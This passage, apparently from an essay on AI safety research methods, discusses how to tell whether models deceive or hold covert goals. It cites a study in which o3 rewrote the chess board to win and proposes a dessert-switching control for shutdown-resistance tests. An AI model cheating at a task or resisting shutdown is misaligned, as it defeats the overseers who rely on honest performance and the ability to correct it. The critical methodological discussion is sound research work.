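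But the example has to show the very thing whose existence is disputed. *AI Deception* defines deception by its effects, as a signal that misleads someone into acting in a way that benefits the sender. One transcript can sometimes establish that. Summerfield and colleagues ask whether a model has a covert goal, and the same transcript may instead come from a model that is following a hint in its instructions or playing a role. *Model Incrimination* likewise argues that behaviour alone can't establish misalignment, because a concerning action may come from confusion.

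Counting how often a model does something can help when a single example isn't enough. When researchers set models to play chess against a much stronger program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence of cheating. They are less convinced by the study's broader definition of hacking, which includes unexpected moves, because an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

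They also suggest a control for tests like the one on shutdown. The experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert, lets it learn that another is better, and measures how often it switches. The instructions conflict in the same way, but switching desserts would not seem sinister. If the model wavers as often over desserts as over shutdown, the shutdown result is no evidence that it wants to survive.
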